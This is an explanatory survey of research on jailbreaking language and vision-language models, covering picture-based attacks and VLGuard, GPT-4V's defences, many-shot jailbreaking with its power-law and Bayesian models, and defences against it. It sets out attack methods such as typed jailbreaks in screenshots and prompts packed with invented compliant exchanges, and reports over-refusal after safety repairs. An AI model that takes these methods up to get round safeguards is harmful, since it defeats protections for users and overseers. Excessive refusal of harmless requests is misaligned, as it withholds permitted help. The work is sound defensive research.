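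Training Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat to read pictures made them more compliant in general. Vicuna answered 9.5 per cent of 200 unsafe questions, while the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on it, answered 26.5 per cent. Llama 2-Chat refused all of about 500 harmful instructions, while MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model built on it, answered 19.0 per cent. Vicuna answered 74.0 per cent of 250 harmless questions that only looked alarming, such as how to shoot a photograph, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2 per cent.

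Part of the cause was training data that was less harmless than developers had assumed. Zong and colleagues checked LLaVA-1.5's data with Llama Guard, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe. It flagged 247 examples, including sexual material, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. Much of this came from chatbot conversations that people had shared online and developers had mixed in with the picture questions.

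The group removed the flagged examples and trained the model again. The share of unsafe questions it answered fell from 26.5 to 22.5 per cent, still more than twice Vicuna's rate. The larger LLaVA-1.5 recovered better, falling from 10.0 to 6.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the Vicuna model it was built on. The remaining loss could come from the harmless data, since Qi and others had shown in 2023 that even a little ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a text model's refusals. It could also come from harmful examples that Llama Guard missed, and the experiment can't separate the two.

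A few bad examples had more effect under LoRA than under full training, although LoRA might be expected to preserve more of the old refusals. LoRA takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before the flagged examples were removed, the smaller model answered 31.0 per cent of the unsafe questions after LoRA and 26.5 per cent after full training. After they were removed, the two methods gave nearly equal rates.

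### A repair with 2,000 pictures

If the problem was that training had not linked pictures to refusals, adding examples that did should help. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of such examples, from 2,000 pictures, 977 of them harmful, such as hateful memes and deceptive advertisements. Each harmful picture came with one instruction and an answer explaining what was wrong. Each harmless picture came with two instructions, one safe and one unsafe, so that the model had to consider the request as well as the image. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, wrote the roughly 3,000 instructions and answers.

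The group trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on this set together with 5,000 ordinary examples. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same ordinary examples and Bianchi and others' text-only safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version answered.

| Safety examples added | Typed request, no picture | Harmful request about a harmless picture | Harmful picture | Request written in the picture |
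|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Text only | 0.0 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 87.0 |
| VLGuard | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The text-only examples fully restored refusals of typed requests but barely changed the behaviour with pictures. This is the most direct evidence for the first explanation, because it rules out the possibility that picture training had merely weakened refusals in general. The repair took less than an hour of training on two graphics processors. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA-1.5's original training data worked about as well, although it made up only 0.3 per cent of that data.

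The repair made LLaVA-1.5 refuse more harmless questions, especially when training left out the ordinary examples. Trained on VLGuard alone, the model answered 41.6 per cent of the 250 harmless questions that looked alarming, down from 91.2 per cent. It would decline, for example, to explain how to "kill" a running computer program. With the 5,000 ordinary examples added, it answered 80.8 per cent. Using only text for those examples gave almost the same result. False refusals therefore roughly doubled, from 8.8 to 19.2 per cent, but Vicuna had refused 26.0 per cent before it was trained on pictures. Average scores on tests of general visual ability did not fall.

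The near-zero rates on harmful pictures are probably optimistic, because Zong and colleagues took the test pictures from the same collections as the training pictures, and GPT-4V wrote the questions for both. The result for requests written in pictures is more convincing, because that test came from Gong's group. The model also learned to refuse harmful requests on some subjects missing from its training. After training on 500 pictures with everything about privacy removed, it still refused all the harmful privacy pictures in the test.

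The treatment worked less well on other models and attacks. Even after treatment, MiniGPT-v2 answered 12.4 per cent of harmful pictures. LLaVA-1.5 still answered 13.1 per cent of typed harmful requests that demanded an agreeable opening, down from 78.3 per cent. Such requests exploit the conflict of objectives that Wei and colleagues had described. Computed adversarial images still made the repaired models more harmful, though less so than before. Zong and colleagues offered VLGuard as an initial layer of safety that would bring protection against harmful pictures up to the standard for text.

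A simpler repair needed no training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues placed a short warning before each question, telling the model to refuse anything harmful. On a tenth of their benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded against the smaller LLaVA-1.5 fell from 77.3 to 15.7 per cent. Other models improved less, which the group attributed to their weaker ability to follow instructions. The benchmark contained only questions that a model should decline or answer with caution, so it could not measure how many harmless requests the warning would also block.

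### What OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4V

OpenAI had dealt with readable pictures before either benchmark appeared, and described the work in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety document dated 25 September 2023. OpenAI also trained GPT-4V in a different order from the open models. It pre-trained the model on text and images together and then applied reinforcement learning, so the model could already process pictures when it learned to refuse. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4V refused harmful text as reliably as the version of GPT-4 without vision.

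OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether old attacks would work again as images. It noted that moving the text into an image defeats any filter that searches the typed prompt for suspicious wording. To fix this, it ran each image through optical character recognition, which converts pictures of words into text, and scored that text with the moderation system it already used for typed messages. OpenAI also made screenshots of a set of requests that the model should refuse. Together, the model and this moderation step refused 100 per cent of them, which was the company's target.

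Checking only the words can't catch a harmful request that uses a picture of an object. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4V usually refused to praise a well-known hate group when the user named it, but sometimes wrote a song or poem praising such a group when given a picture and no name. To address this, the company used what it called image synonyms. GPT-4 picked the most harmful phrases in existing text examples, and OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, such as a knife in place of the word "kill". People then removed the poor substitutions. OpenAI used the resulting examples to test and train the model, which is essentially the approach that Zong and colleagues published five months later.

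After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2 per cent of requests for illicit advice in an internal evaluation. The 100 per cent figure for screenshots came from a different test, and only that figure includes the separate refusal system. Both tests concerned requests that the model should refuse, so they do not measure how often it refused harmless pictures. They also covered attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Gong and colleagues later reported that variations on their pictures could still jailbreak GPT-4V and its successor GPT-4o.

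### Which repairs lasted

Developers still test refusals on pictures separately from refusals on text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results on forbidden requests that combine the two. The new models did about as well as their predecessors, except that GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse on self-harm requests with images. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a general improvement on the same kind of test for OpenAI's 2026 flagship. OpenAI also runs classifiers around that model in production as a further safeguard.

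Filters no longer need to turn a picture into text before checking it. In April 2026 OpenAI described a safety model for its image-making tool, ChatGPT Images 2.0, that examines text and image inputs directly and blocks requests that break the rules. Such a model can in principle recognise both depicted objects and written words, whereas optical character recognition reads only text.

Training on safety examples with pictures also remained in use, and researchers still treat VLGuard as a standard example of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, argue that methods of this type often depend on large datasets and harm general ability. The first criticism seems not to fit VLGuard, which used only 2,000 pictures. They also mark VLGuard as having no component to protect general ability, although the 5,000 ordinary examples largely served that purpose. They class warnings added to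 the prompt, which others had developed since 2023, as outside protection that anyone running an open model can remove.

Zhang and colleagues still used *MM-SafetyBench*, keeping 972 of its questions, the same number as in its eight plainly harmful areas. They found that models continue to refuse less often when a request includes a picture. Unlike the 2023 explanation, theirs is that the refusals learned from text remain available when a picture is present, but harmful pictures produce vectors outside the region that triggers them.

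## April 2024: many-shot jailbreaking

On 2 April 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic reported that refusals learned on short messages often failed at the end of a very long prompt. They filled the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a new harmful question. With enough exchanges, the model usually answered it. They called this many-shot jailbreaking, because researchers call each worked example in a prompt a "shot".

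Two groups had described the same trick with a handful of examples in 2023. In the version of the study presented later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Anthropic judged that ordinary safety training handles the version with only a few examples. Larger context windows made room for hundreds.

### Disclosure before publication

Before publishing the paper, Anthropic met other developers of language models to describe the jailbreak and share its findings on defences. It had also added some protection to its own systems.

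Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing the study. The problem had proved hard to fix, and Anthropic wanted more researchers working on it. It had already told academics and competitors about the problem in confidence, and it hoped developers would get used to sharing such discoveries. The method was so simple that somebody else would probably find it soon. Finally, Anthropic did not think the models of early 2024 could cause truly catastrophic harm, but thought later ones might, so it was a good time to look for weaknesses.

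The third reason is hard to dispute, since the short form had already been published. The fourth holds only while models are fairly weak, and would be a reason against publishing a similar discovery about a much more capable model.

### Hundreds of invented exchanges

An internal Anthropic model that was trained to follow instructions, but not trained to refuse, wrote the exchanges. The researchers tested up to 256 of them at a time, in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0 and used three kinds of test.

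For the first, the team generated about 10,000 harmful requests that the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would forbid, and read a sample of 200 from each of four categories to check that a direct answer would be harmful. Claude 2.0 then sorted the replies into refusals and harmful answers. On 2,000 replies that people had also labelled, it agreed with them about 98 per cent of the time.

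The second test used yes-or-no personality questions, which asked whether the model would endorse a statement typical of, say, a psychopath or a narcissist. Although answering yes would not help anyone commit a crime, the questions are useful because safety training suppresses that answer and because the probability of a one-word answer is easy to measure.

In the third test, the team placed 568 harmless questions from ordinary users after examples in which the assistant replied with abuse, and counted how often the model insulted the user.

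### Results from 5 examples to 256

According to Anthropic's summary, the method did not work at all on harmful requests with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The study's detailed figures, which give the percentage of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered, only go up to 205 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
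|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The word "consistently" is a little strong, because at 205 examples the model still refused most requests about violence and at least a quarter of the rest. Its compliance rate was rising in every category, though, and showed no sign of levelling off.

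The table also helps explain why nobody had run into the problem earlier. At about 300 tokens per exchange, a 4,000-token window holds about 13 examples, and with that few the attack almost never worked. The 9,000-token window that Claude had until May 2023 holds about 30, which would have given success rates of roughly 4 to 18 per cent. The 100,000-token window that replaced it holds more than 300. Anthropic concluded that an update that looks harmless, such as a longer context window, can create a weakness its developer did not anticipate.

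Claude 2.0 needed fewer examples to produce insults. It insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256. The team also tested the personality questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the psychopath's answer almost every time. The team left out Google's models because Google did not let outsiders read the probabilities that the measurements needed. The study compared developers only on these one-word answers, and its figures for harmful requests come from Claude 2.0 alone.

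### Changes of topic and format

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have a few hundred examples of it to put in a prompt. Anthropic therefore tested prompts whose examples and final question covered different subjects. The method failed when all the examples concerned discrimination and the final question concerned deception. With examples from every category except deception, it worked about as well on that question as when deception was included. For final questions in the other categories, leaving out examples on the same topic usually lowered the success rate somewhat, but the rate still rose with the number of examples.

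Examples on one subject seem to teach the model to comply on that subject, while varied examples seem to teach it to comply in general. The team speculated that a long and varied enough prompt might work for any question, which worried them because the person asking would not need to know anything about the subject.

The researchers also changed the dialogue's format, since a developer might try to detect the jailbreak by its repeated speaker labels. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The jailbreak still worked, and the changes even seemed to make it somewhat more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard format.

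An experiment on the model's internal activations suggests why the labels matter so little. The researchers computed the direction in activation space that separates the assistant's label from the user's, then replaced both labels with unrelated words, such as the names of two fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for each new word moved along that direction to the side of the label it had replaced, so the model had inferred from the text alone which word stood for which speaker. This happened even when the conversation began with the assistant's turn, which never occurs in normal use. Role markers are only a learned convention, so it is not surprising that a model can learn another one while processing a prompt.

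The study also found that adding an older jailbreak, of the kind that exploits competing objectives, reduced the number of examples needed.

### Access, and a second test on HarmBench

The plain form of many-shot jailbreaking required the programming interface that developers use to build products on a model, because ChatGPT and Claude's website did not let users insert invented turns into the conversation history. It was therefore available to anyone with a developer account but not to casual users. The need to edit the history also distinguishes it from the attacks that Wei and colleagues had studied in 2023, in which the user could not do so.

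A separate part of Anthropic's team repeated the experiment with its own code. It used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests published in 2024 for comparing jailbreaks, in areas such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and misinformation. GPT-4 judged the replies. Its verdicts had matched HarmBench's own labels on 91 per cent of about 200,000 earlier replies. The team inspected the disagreements and found that HarmBench had more often wrongly labelled a reply as harmful.

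With 128 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 answered 31 per cent of the requests. In HarmBench's published results for the same model, the best earlier method that needed no access to the weights succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Direct requests, jailbreaks written by people and a method based on persuasion all scored zero. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with other methods raised the success rate to about 40 per cent.

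The 31 per cent may be an underestimate, because the team had to build its prompts from the same 200 requests. Success rates were lowest in the categories with the fewest requests, which were also the least represented in the prompts. The team called the work an unofficial replication, which seems right. It shows that the result did not depend on one set of questions or one piece of code, but the same company ran it on the same model. Outside confirmation came later, on smaller models. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using up to 48 examples. Panickssery had also worked on the original study.

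### The power law

Success rates are a crude measure when a model nearly always refuses. Claude 2.0 answered almost none of the harmful requests with either 4 or 8 examples in the prompt, but a harmful answer may have been much more likely with 8. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it produced that answer.

This measure is usually reported as the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so more likely answers score lower. An answer with a probability of 1 scores 0, one with a probability of one half scores about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a million scores about 13.8. A one-word answer can score close to 0, but an answer of several paragraphs scores in the hundreds even when the model is likely to give a similar answer, because the score adds up a term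 for every token in one exact wording. For long answers, the trend in the score is therefore more informative than its level.

On every task the team tried, the score fell along the same kind of curve as the number of examples grew:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ shots})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left-hand side is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over many questions (the $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average). On the right, $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. $C$ is the starting height of the curve, which Anthropic calls the intercept. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the curve falls as examples accumulate. $K$ is a floor, which the curve approaches but never goes below, however many examples the prompt contains. A curve of this form is a power law. When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

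$$\log(\text{score})=\log C-\alpha\log n,$$

so a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line that starts at a height set by $C$ and slopes down at a rate set by $\alpha$.

The formula is an approximation that gives an infinite score when there are no examples, so $C$ can only loosely describe how the model behaves when someone simply asks. Anthropic also tried a version that replaces $n$ with $1+n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is an extra parameter, so that the score stays finite at zero examples. On the personality questions, this version was accurate even for small numbers of examples, although an extra parameter always makes a curve easier to fit.

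An invented example illustrates the difference between the two main parameters. Suppose that $K=0$ and that a model reliably gives harmful answers once the score has dropped to 10. The number of examples needed is then

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{10}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $C=100$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this is $10^2$, or 100 examples. If better safety training doubled $C$ to 200, the number would rise to $20^2$, or 400. If the training instead left $C$ at 100 and halved $\alpha$ to 0.25, the number would rise to $10^4$, or 10,000. At 300 tokens per example, these three prompts would take up 30,000, 120,000 and 3 million tokens.

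Raising the intercept therefore delays the failure without preventing it. In the example, doubling $C$ means the prompt must be four times as long to reach the threshold, but context windows grew about 250-fold in thirteen months. Lowering the exponent is far more effective, and if $\alpha$ reached zero, adding examples would have no effect. A floor above the threshold would also prevent the failure, since with $K=12$ the score could never fall to 10.

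A high enough intercept might still protect a model in practice, because every real model has a limited context window. But the study's results on combined jailbreaks suggest that an attacker can lower the intercept by other means. Anthropic's attempts to train the effect away mostly raised the intercept, while Ackerman and Panickssery later reported some success in changing the slope.

In terms of the power law, changing the speaker labels altered the intercept but left the exponent almost unchanged. The exponents were similar for the four categories of harmful request, though the requests differed greatly in content.

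More worryingly, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so attacks on them needed fewer examples. In the invented case, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 would cut the number of examples from 100 to 10. As with GPT-4 and encoded prompts, the weakness comes with an ability that developers want.

The effect of size varied by task, however. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the team found that a different formula fitted a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems. In that formula, size changes only the floor, not the exponent. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Larger models seem to pick up harmful patterns faster, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that exponents grow with size.

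### The case for in-context learning

Anthropic explains many-shot jailbreaking as a case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with the name of another country, a language model will supply its capital without being told to. Developers value this ability, and it generally improves with more examples. The examples in a many-shot prompt show an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that is the pattern for the model to continue.

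The main evidence is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. The team measured in-context learning on six public tests of logic, general knowledge, common sense and similar skills, using the pretrained model from which it made Claude 2.0. In each case the score of the correct answer fell as a power law in the number of examples. Earlier work had found that a model's predictions of ordinary text also improve as a power law in the number of preceding tokens.

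The researchers analysed a simplified model based on induction heads to see why a power law might arise. An attention head is a component of a language model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 study of small and large models, describes induction heads as attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. The study argues that such heads also play a major part in more general in-context learning.

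Anthropic's simplified model works in three steps. Early layers summarise each example as a vector $v_i$ at the example's last token. A single head then averages the $n$ summaries,

$$h_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i,$$

and the later layers use this average, together with the final question, to produce an answer. With few examples the average is noisy, because it depends on which examples happen to be in the prompt. As $n$ grows it settles towards a fixed vector, which represents what the examples have in common. The noise pushes the answer in one direction as often as the other, so to a first approximation its effects cancel. What remains is a smaller effect that depends on the variance of the average, and the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The expected probability of a harmful answer is therefore roughly

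$$p_n\approx p_\infty+\frac{c}{n},$$

where $p_\infty$ is the probability after endlessly many examples and $c$ is a constant that depends on the model and on how much the examples vary. This is a power law with $\alpha=1$, and if $p_\infty$ is not zero, the negative log-likelihood follows one too.

The derivation shows that averaging examples is enough to produce a power law, without a special mechanism for harmful behaviour. It explains the measurements less well, because the simplified model gives the same exponent for every task and model size, whereas Anthropic had measured exponents that grew with model size. The team left testing the mechanism in real models to future work.

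Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) at Berkeley studied a different toy model in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chat models, with only about 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt listed the horizontal position $x$ and height $y$ of points on a curve, then gave the $x$ of one more point. The network had to predict that point's $y$. Every curve was a randomly chosen polynomial, so the network could do the task only by working out the curve from the points in the prompt.

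The group then trained the network further to clamp its predictions at a ceiling $T$. If the curve $p(x)$ rose above the ceiling, the network had to answer $T$:

$$\text{answer}=\min\big(p(x),\,T\big).$$

This stands in for refusal, because the network can still work out the true height but has learned not to give it. Finally, the group put unclamped points into the prompt and asked for a height above the ceiling. The more of these points the prompt contained, the more likely the network was to give that height.

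The experiment shows that the effect does not depend on language, or on anything a model has learned about good and bad behaviour. The network learns from examples, so examples could undo a habit that further training had added. Wilcoxson and colleagues acknowledged that the only link to real language models is similar behaviour. The result is also easier to get in this toy network than in a chat model, because the network's only information about a curve was the points it was given.

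### Examples as evidence

Two later groups described the same process as an accumulation of evidence. In this account, a model's predictions change as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the text it is continuing, one in which the assistant complies with harmful requests and one in which it refuses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, says that each new example multiplies the odds between the hypotheses. If an exchange is $r$ times as likely to occur in a conversation with a compliant assistant, then after $n$ exchanges

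$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times r^{\,n}.$$

In another invented case, safety training has reduced the odds of a compliant assistant to one in a million, and each example doubles them. Twenty examples make the odds about even. If better training cut the starting odds another millionfold, to one in a trillion, the prompt would only need to be twice as long, with forty examples.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford derived a law of this type in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) and fitted it to seven chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests included reasoning problems, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. The Bayesian law fitted about as well as Anthropic's power law, with an average error of 0.163 against 0.168. A logistic curve did slightly better, at 0.160, but most of the differences were too small to be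 statistically significant.

The Bayesian law has the advantage of separate, interpretable parameters for the starting odds and the effect of each example. The group used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back, and the group concluded that fine-tuning had not made it harder to learn from a prompt. This result, from a different laboratory using a different model and formula, agrees with Anthropic's finding that safety training mostly changes the intercept.

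Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether the account could predict when a model's behaviour flips. They replicated the many-shot effect on personality questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Strict use of Bayes' rule would give every example the same weight, but the measurements showed that later examples counted for less. The group therefore added a discount and wrote the logarithm of the odds as

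$$\log(\text{odds})=b+\gamma\,n^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $b$ represents the model's starting inclination, which is negative for behaviour that training has suppressed, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence in each example, and $\beta$ is the discount. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the two terms on the right cancel, at

$$n^{*}=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

The group could also change $b$ directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, a technique called activation steering. Steering towards the suppressed behaviour reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased the number. Across personalities and steering strengths, the predicted and observed flipping points had a correlation of 0.97. Close to the flipping point, a few more examples changed the behaviour abruptly, although the evidence had been building up smoothly.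 This fits Anthropic's table, where the rates stay near zero for a long run and then rise steeply.

These predictions are good but cover a narrow range. The questions had only two answers, the main results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the formula describes averages over many prompts better than it describes individual prompts. The group assumed the discount because earlier studies had found power laws, so the formula does not explain why later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues did not determine how a network would do this updating internally.

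### What the explanation leaves unproved

This evidence makes it likely that many-shot jailbreaking depends on in-context learning, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Anthropic's strongest original evidence was that harmful and harmless tasks produce curves of the same shape, but several formulas fit those curves almost equally well. For this reason, Arora and colleagues said they had not proved that language models learn in a Bayesian way. A shared shape is even weaker evidence that two tasks use the same parts of a network, since unrelated processes can also produce power laws.

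Induction heads may not be the right part of the network to study. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) searched for the heads that have the greatest effect when a model learns a task from a few examples. Most of them attended to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but several did not behave like induction heads when the prompt was a repeated sequence of random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and treats these heads and induction heads as distinct but correlated mechanisms. Anthropic's simplified model fits either group, because it requires only some head that averages over examples. None of these experiments shows which heads are responsible when a many-shot prompt jailbreaks a large chat model.

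If the same circuits support both harmful and harmless learning from examples, then, as Anthropic warned, it may be difficult to protect a model without damaging an ability that its users rely on. If the circuits are partly separate, training could in principle suppress harmful learning and spare the rest. Anthropic also cites a theorem published in 2023 that gives reason for pessimism. It shows that if a model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, a sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. The later experiments could not establish that models do update this way.

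A prompt's length may also matter, apart from the examples in it. Later experiments, including *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), found that even harmless filler, which gives the model no pattern of compliance to copy, can weaken refusals. Anthropic's results suggest that length was not the main cause in Claude 2.0, because a long prompt with examples only about discrimination did not get the model to answer questions about deception. Anthropic did not test a prompt of the same length filled with unrelated text, which would have separated the effect of length from the effect of the examples.

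## 2024–2025: attempts to train the many-shot effect away

If a model stops refusing at the end of long prompts because its safety training used short ones, a developer could train it on long ones. Each new example would contain many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and would end with the model refusing. Anthropic tried this before it published many-shot jailbreaking and found that the attack still worked but needed a longer prompt. In July 2024 Meta said that the same kind of training had worked on Llama 3. In April 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery got it to work on a small open model and proposed an explanation for why Anthropic's version had failed.

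Researchers disagree mostly about whether training can lower the exponent of the power law or only raise its intercept, which means the attack needs more examples but still works.

### Anthropic's training raised only the intercept

Anthropic first checked whether its ordinary training was already solving the problem. It measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the test in which examples lead the model to insult the user. For reinforcement learning, it also used requests for deceptive content. As training went on, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same.

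The intercept rose so sharply during reinforcement learning that the team checked whether the rise was an artefact. Reinforcement learning can change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on its preferred words, which shifts the likelihood scores even if the preferences stay the same. The team rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities by various amounts to measure this effect. Even the best setting lowered the intercept by much less than it had risen, so most of the improvement was probably real.

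The team then trained the model directly on the attack. Each new training prompt contained between one and ten invented exchanges and a final question. The questions in the exchanges, their answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, and the correct final answer was harmless in all eight combinations. A model that learned this would behave well whatever came before the question. The team ran supervised fine-tuning for about a billion tokens and tested the model on prompts with up to 30 exchanges.

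After the training, harmful answers started out less likely, but further examples of harmful behaviour raised their probability almost as fast as before. The training had clearly worked in one respect, because the model now gave harmless answers without any examples, so a prompt full of harmless exchanges no longer made them more likely.

Reinforcement learning on the attack gave the same pattern. The team started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. The reward model penalised harmful answers. Over 200 training steps the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed. Raising the share of attack prompts to as much as half made no clear difference. Raising the floor of the curve would have been another way to stop the attack, but it did not rise much either.

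In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that this training had "merely delayed the jailbreak", but in the study the team left open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning would do better. The tests stopped at 30 examples, although Claude 2.0 had answered large numbers of harmful requests only when given about 64 or more. Anthropic assumed that the power law would hold at the lengths it had not tested.

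### A warning before and after the prompt

Changing the prompt worked much better than changing the model. Anthropic put 256 harmful questions to Claude 2.0 after many-shot prompts of different lengths and tested two additions to the prompt. One was a set of 20 other harmful questions with Claude's own refusals, placed before the attack. The other was a warning, placed before the attack and again after the final question, that the text might be a trick. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 answered 61 per cent of the questions with no defence, 54 per cent with the refusals and 2 per cent with the warning.

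According to the study's main text, these rates are for requests for deceptive content, but its appendix describes questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61 per cent is close to the 59 per cent average of the four categories at 205 examples and well below the 73 per cent for deception.

Position probably explains much of the gap between the two defences. The 20 refusals came before 205 examples of compliance, whereas half of the warning came last. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested position directly on Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. With no defence, the model answered 63.5 per cent of harmful requests from HarmBench. Adding one refusal example lowered this to 58.0 per cent when it was at the start of the prompt, 42.5 per cent when it was in the middle, and 4.2 per cent when it came after the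 final question.

Anthropic did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful. A model prompted to treat every message as a possible trick may refuse harmless requests, or stop following harmless examples that a user supplied on purpose. Anthropic left the comparison of safety with usefulness to future work and was still studying the trade-off for its Claude 3 models when it published. The attacks in the test were also not adapted to the warning, whereas a real attacker who knew about it could try to counter it.

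### Meta's claim for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published less than four months after Anthropic's study, describes how Meta's Llama team dealt with the problem. The Llama 3.1 models needed some protection because they could take in 128,000 tokens, about thirty times as many as Llama 2. Meta had pre-trained them with a window of 8,000 tokens and then extended it through further training.

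Meta used a remedy much like the one Anthropic had tried. It added supervised fine-tuning examples in which the model behaves safely despite unsafe behaviour earlier in the text. According to Meta, this "effectively" neutralised even attacks with 256 examples. It had little or no effect on false refusals or on most measures of helpfulness, but Meta did not say which measures got worse.

Meta ran two tests. In DocQA (document question answering), it gave the model a long document containing information that someone could misuse and asked questions about it. In the many-shot test, it built an artificial chat history of unsafe requests and unsafe answers, then added a final request unrelated to them. The published results cover the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, and two unnamed competitors. Llama gave fewer unsafe answers than one competitor and refused fewer harmless requests.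 It was much safer than the other but refused more harmless requests.

The false-refusal figures come only from the document test. Meta had no harmless counterpart to its many-shot prompts, such as a chat history full of unsafe answers that ends with an innocent question. Anthropic's training mix had included such prompts. Meta's evidence therefore does not show whether its models became too likely to refuse harmless questions in long conversations that contain something unpleasant.

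Meta also published few details of the repair. It did not give the number or length of the training examples, the rate of unsafe answers before the repair, or how the rate changed as the attack grew longer. It acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the results because the tests were internal. The unrelated final request may also have made the many-shot test easier to pass. Anthropic's attack had carried over to a new subject only when the examples were varied, and Meta did not describe how varied its histories were.

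Because Meta released the models, other researchers could test them, and their results show that the claim about 256 examples does not hold for every model in the family. With 48 examples in the prompt, Ackerman and Panickssery got harmful answers from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 44 per cent of the questions in one set. Arora and colleagues had also found that enough examples brought harmful behaviour back in this model. Meta may have protected the 405-billion-parameter model better. It reported that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to reach similar safety, and that it adjusted the mix for each size.

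Openly harmful questions about a document may also be easier to refuse than harmful aims the model has to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had received extra safety training. Both gave only safe answers when the long text stated the harmful aim outright. When the model had to piece the aim together from separate fragments, 18 per cent of one version's answers and 45 per cent of the other's were unsafe.

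### Why deleting the role markers helps

A company that runs a model can delete role markers from a user's message before the model receives it. Ackerman and Panickssery combined this step, which they call input sanitisation, with further training.

Training ties the assistant marker to the model's own answers, so an invented exchange with genuine markers looks like a record of what the model has just done, and the natural continuation is more of the same. Once the company deletes the markers, the whole invented conversation sits inside one user message, where the model has learned that bad behaviour may appear and should not be copied. The attacker can still label the speakers with ordinary words or symbols, but the model has to infer what the labels mean.

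Whether deleting the markers works depends on who controls the input. Anyone running an open model can leave them in. Some programming interfaces also accept earlier assistant turns from the customer and put genuine markers around them, so deleting markers from the user's text would not help there.

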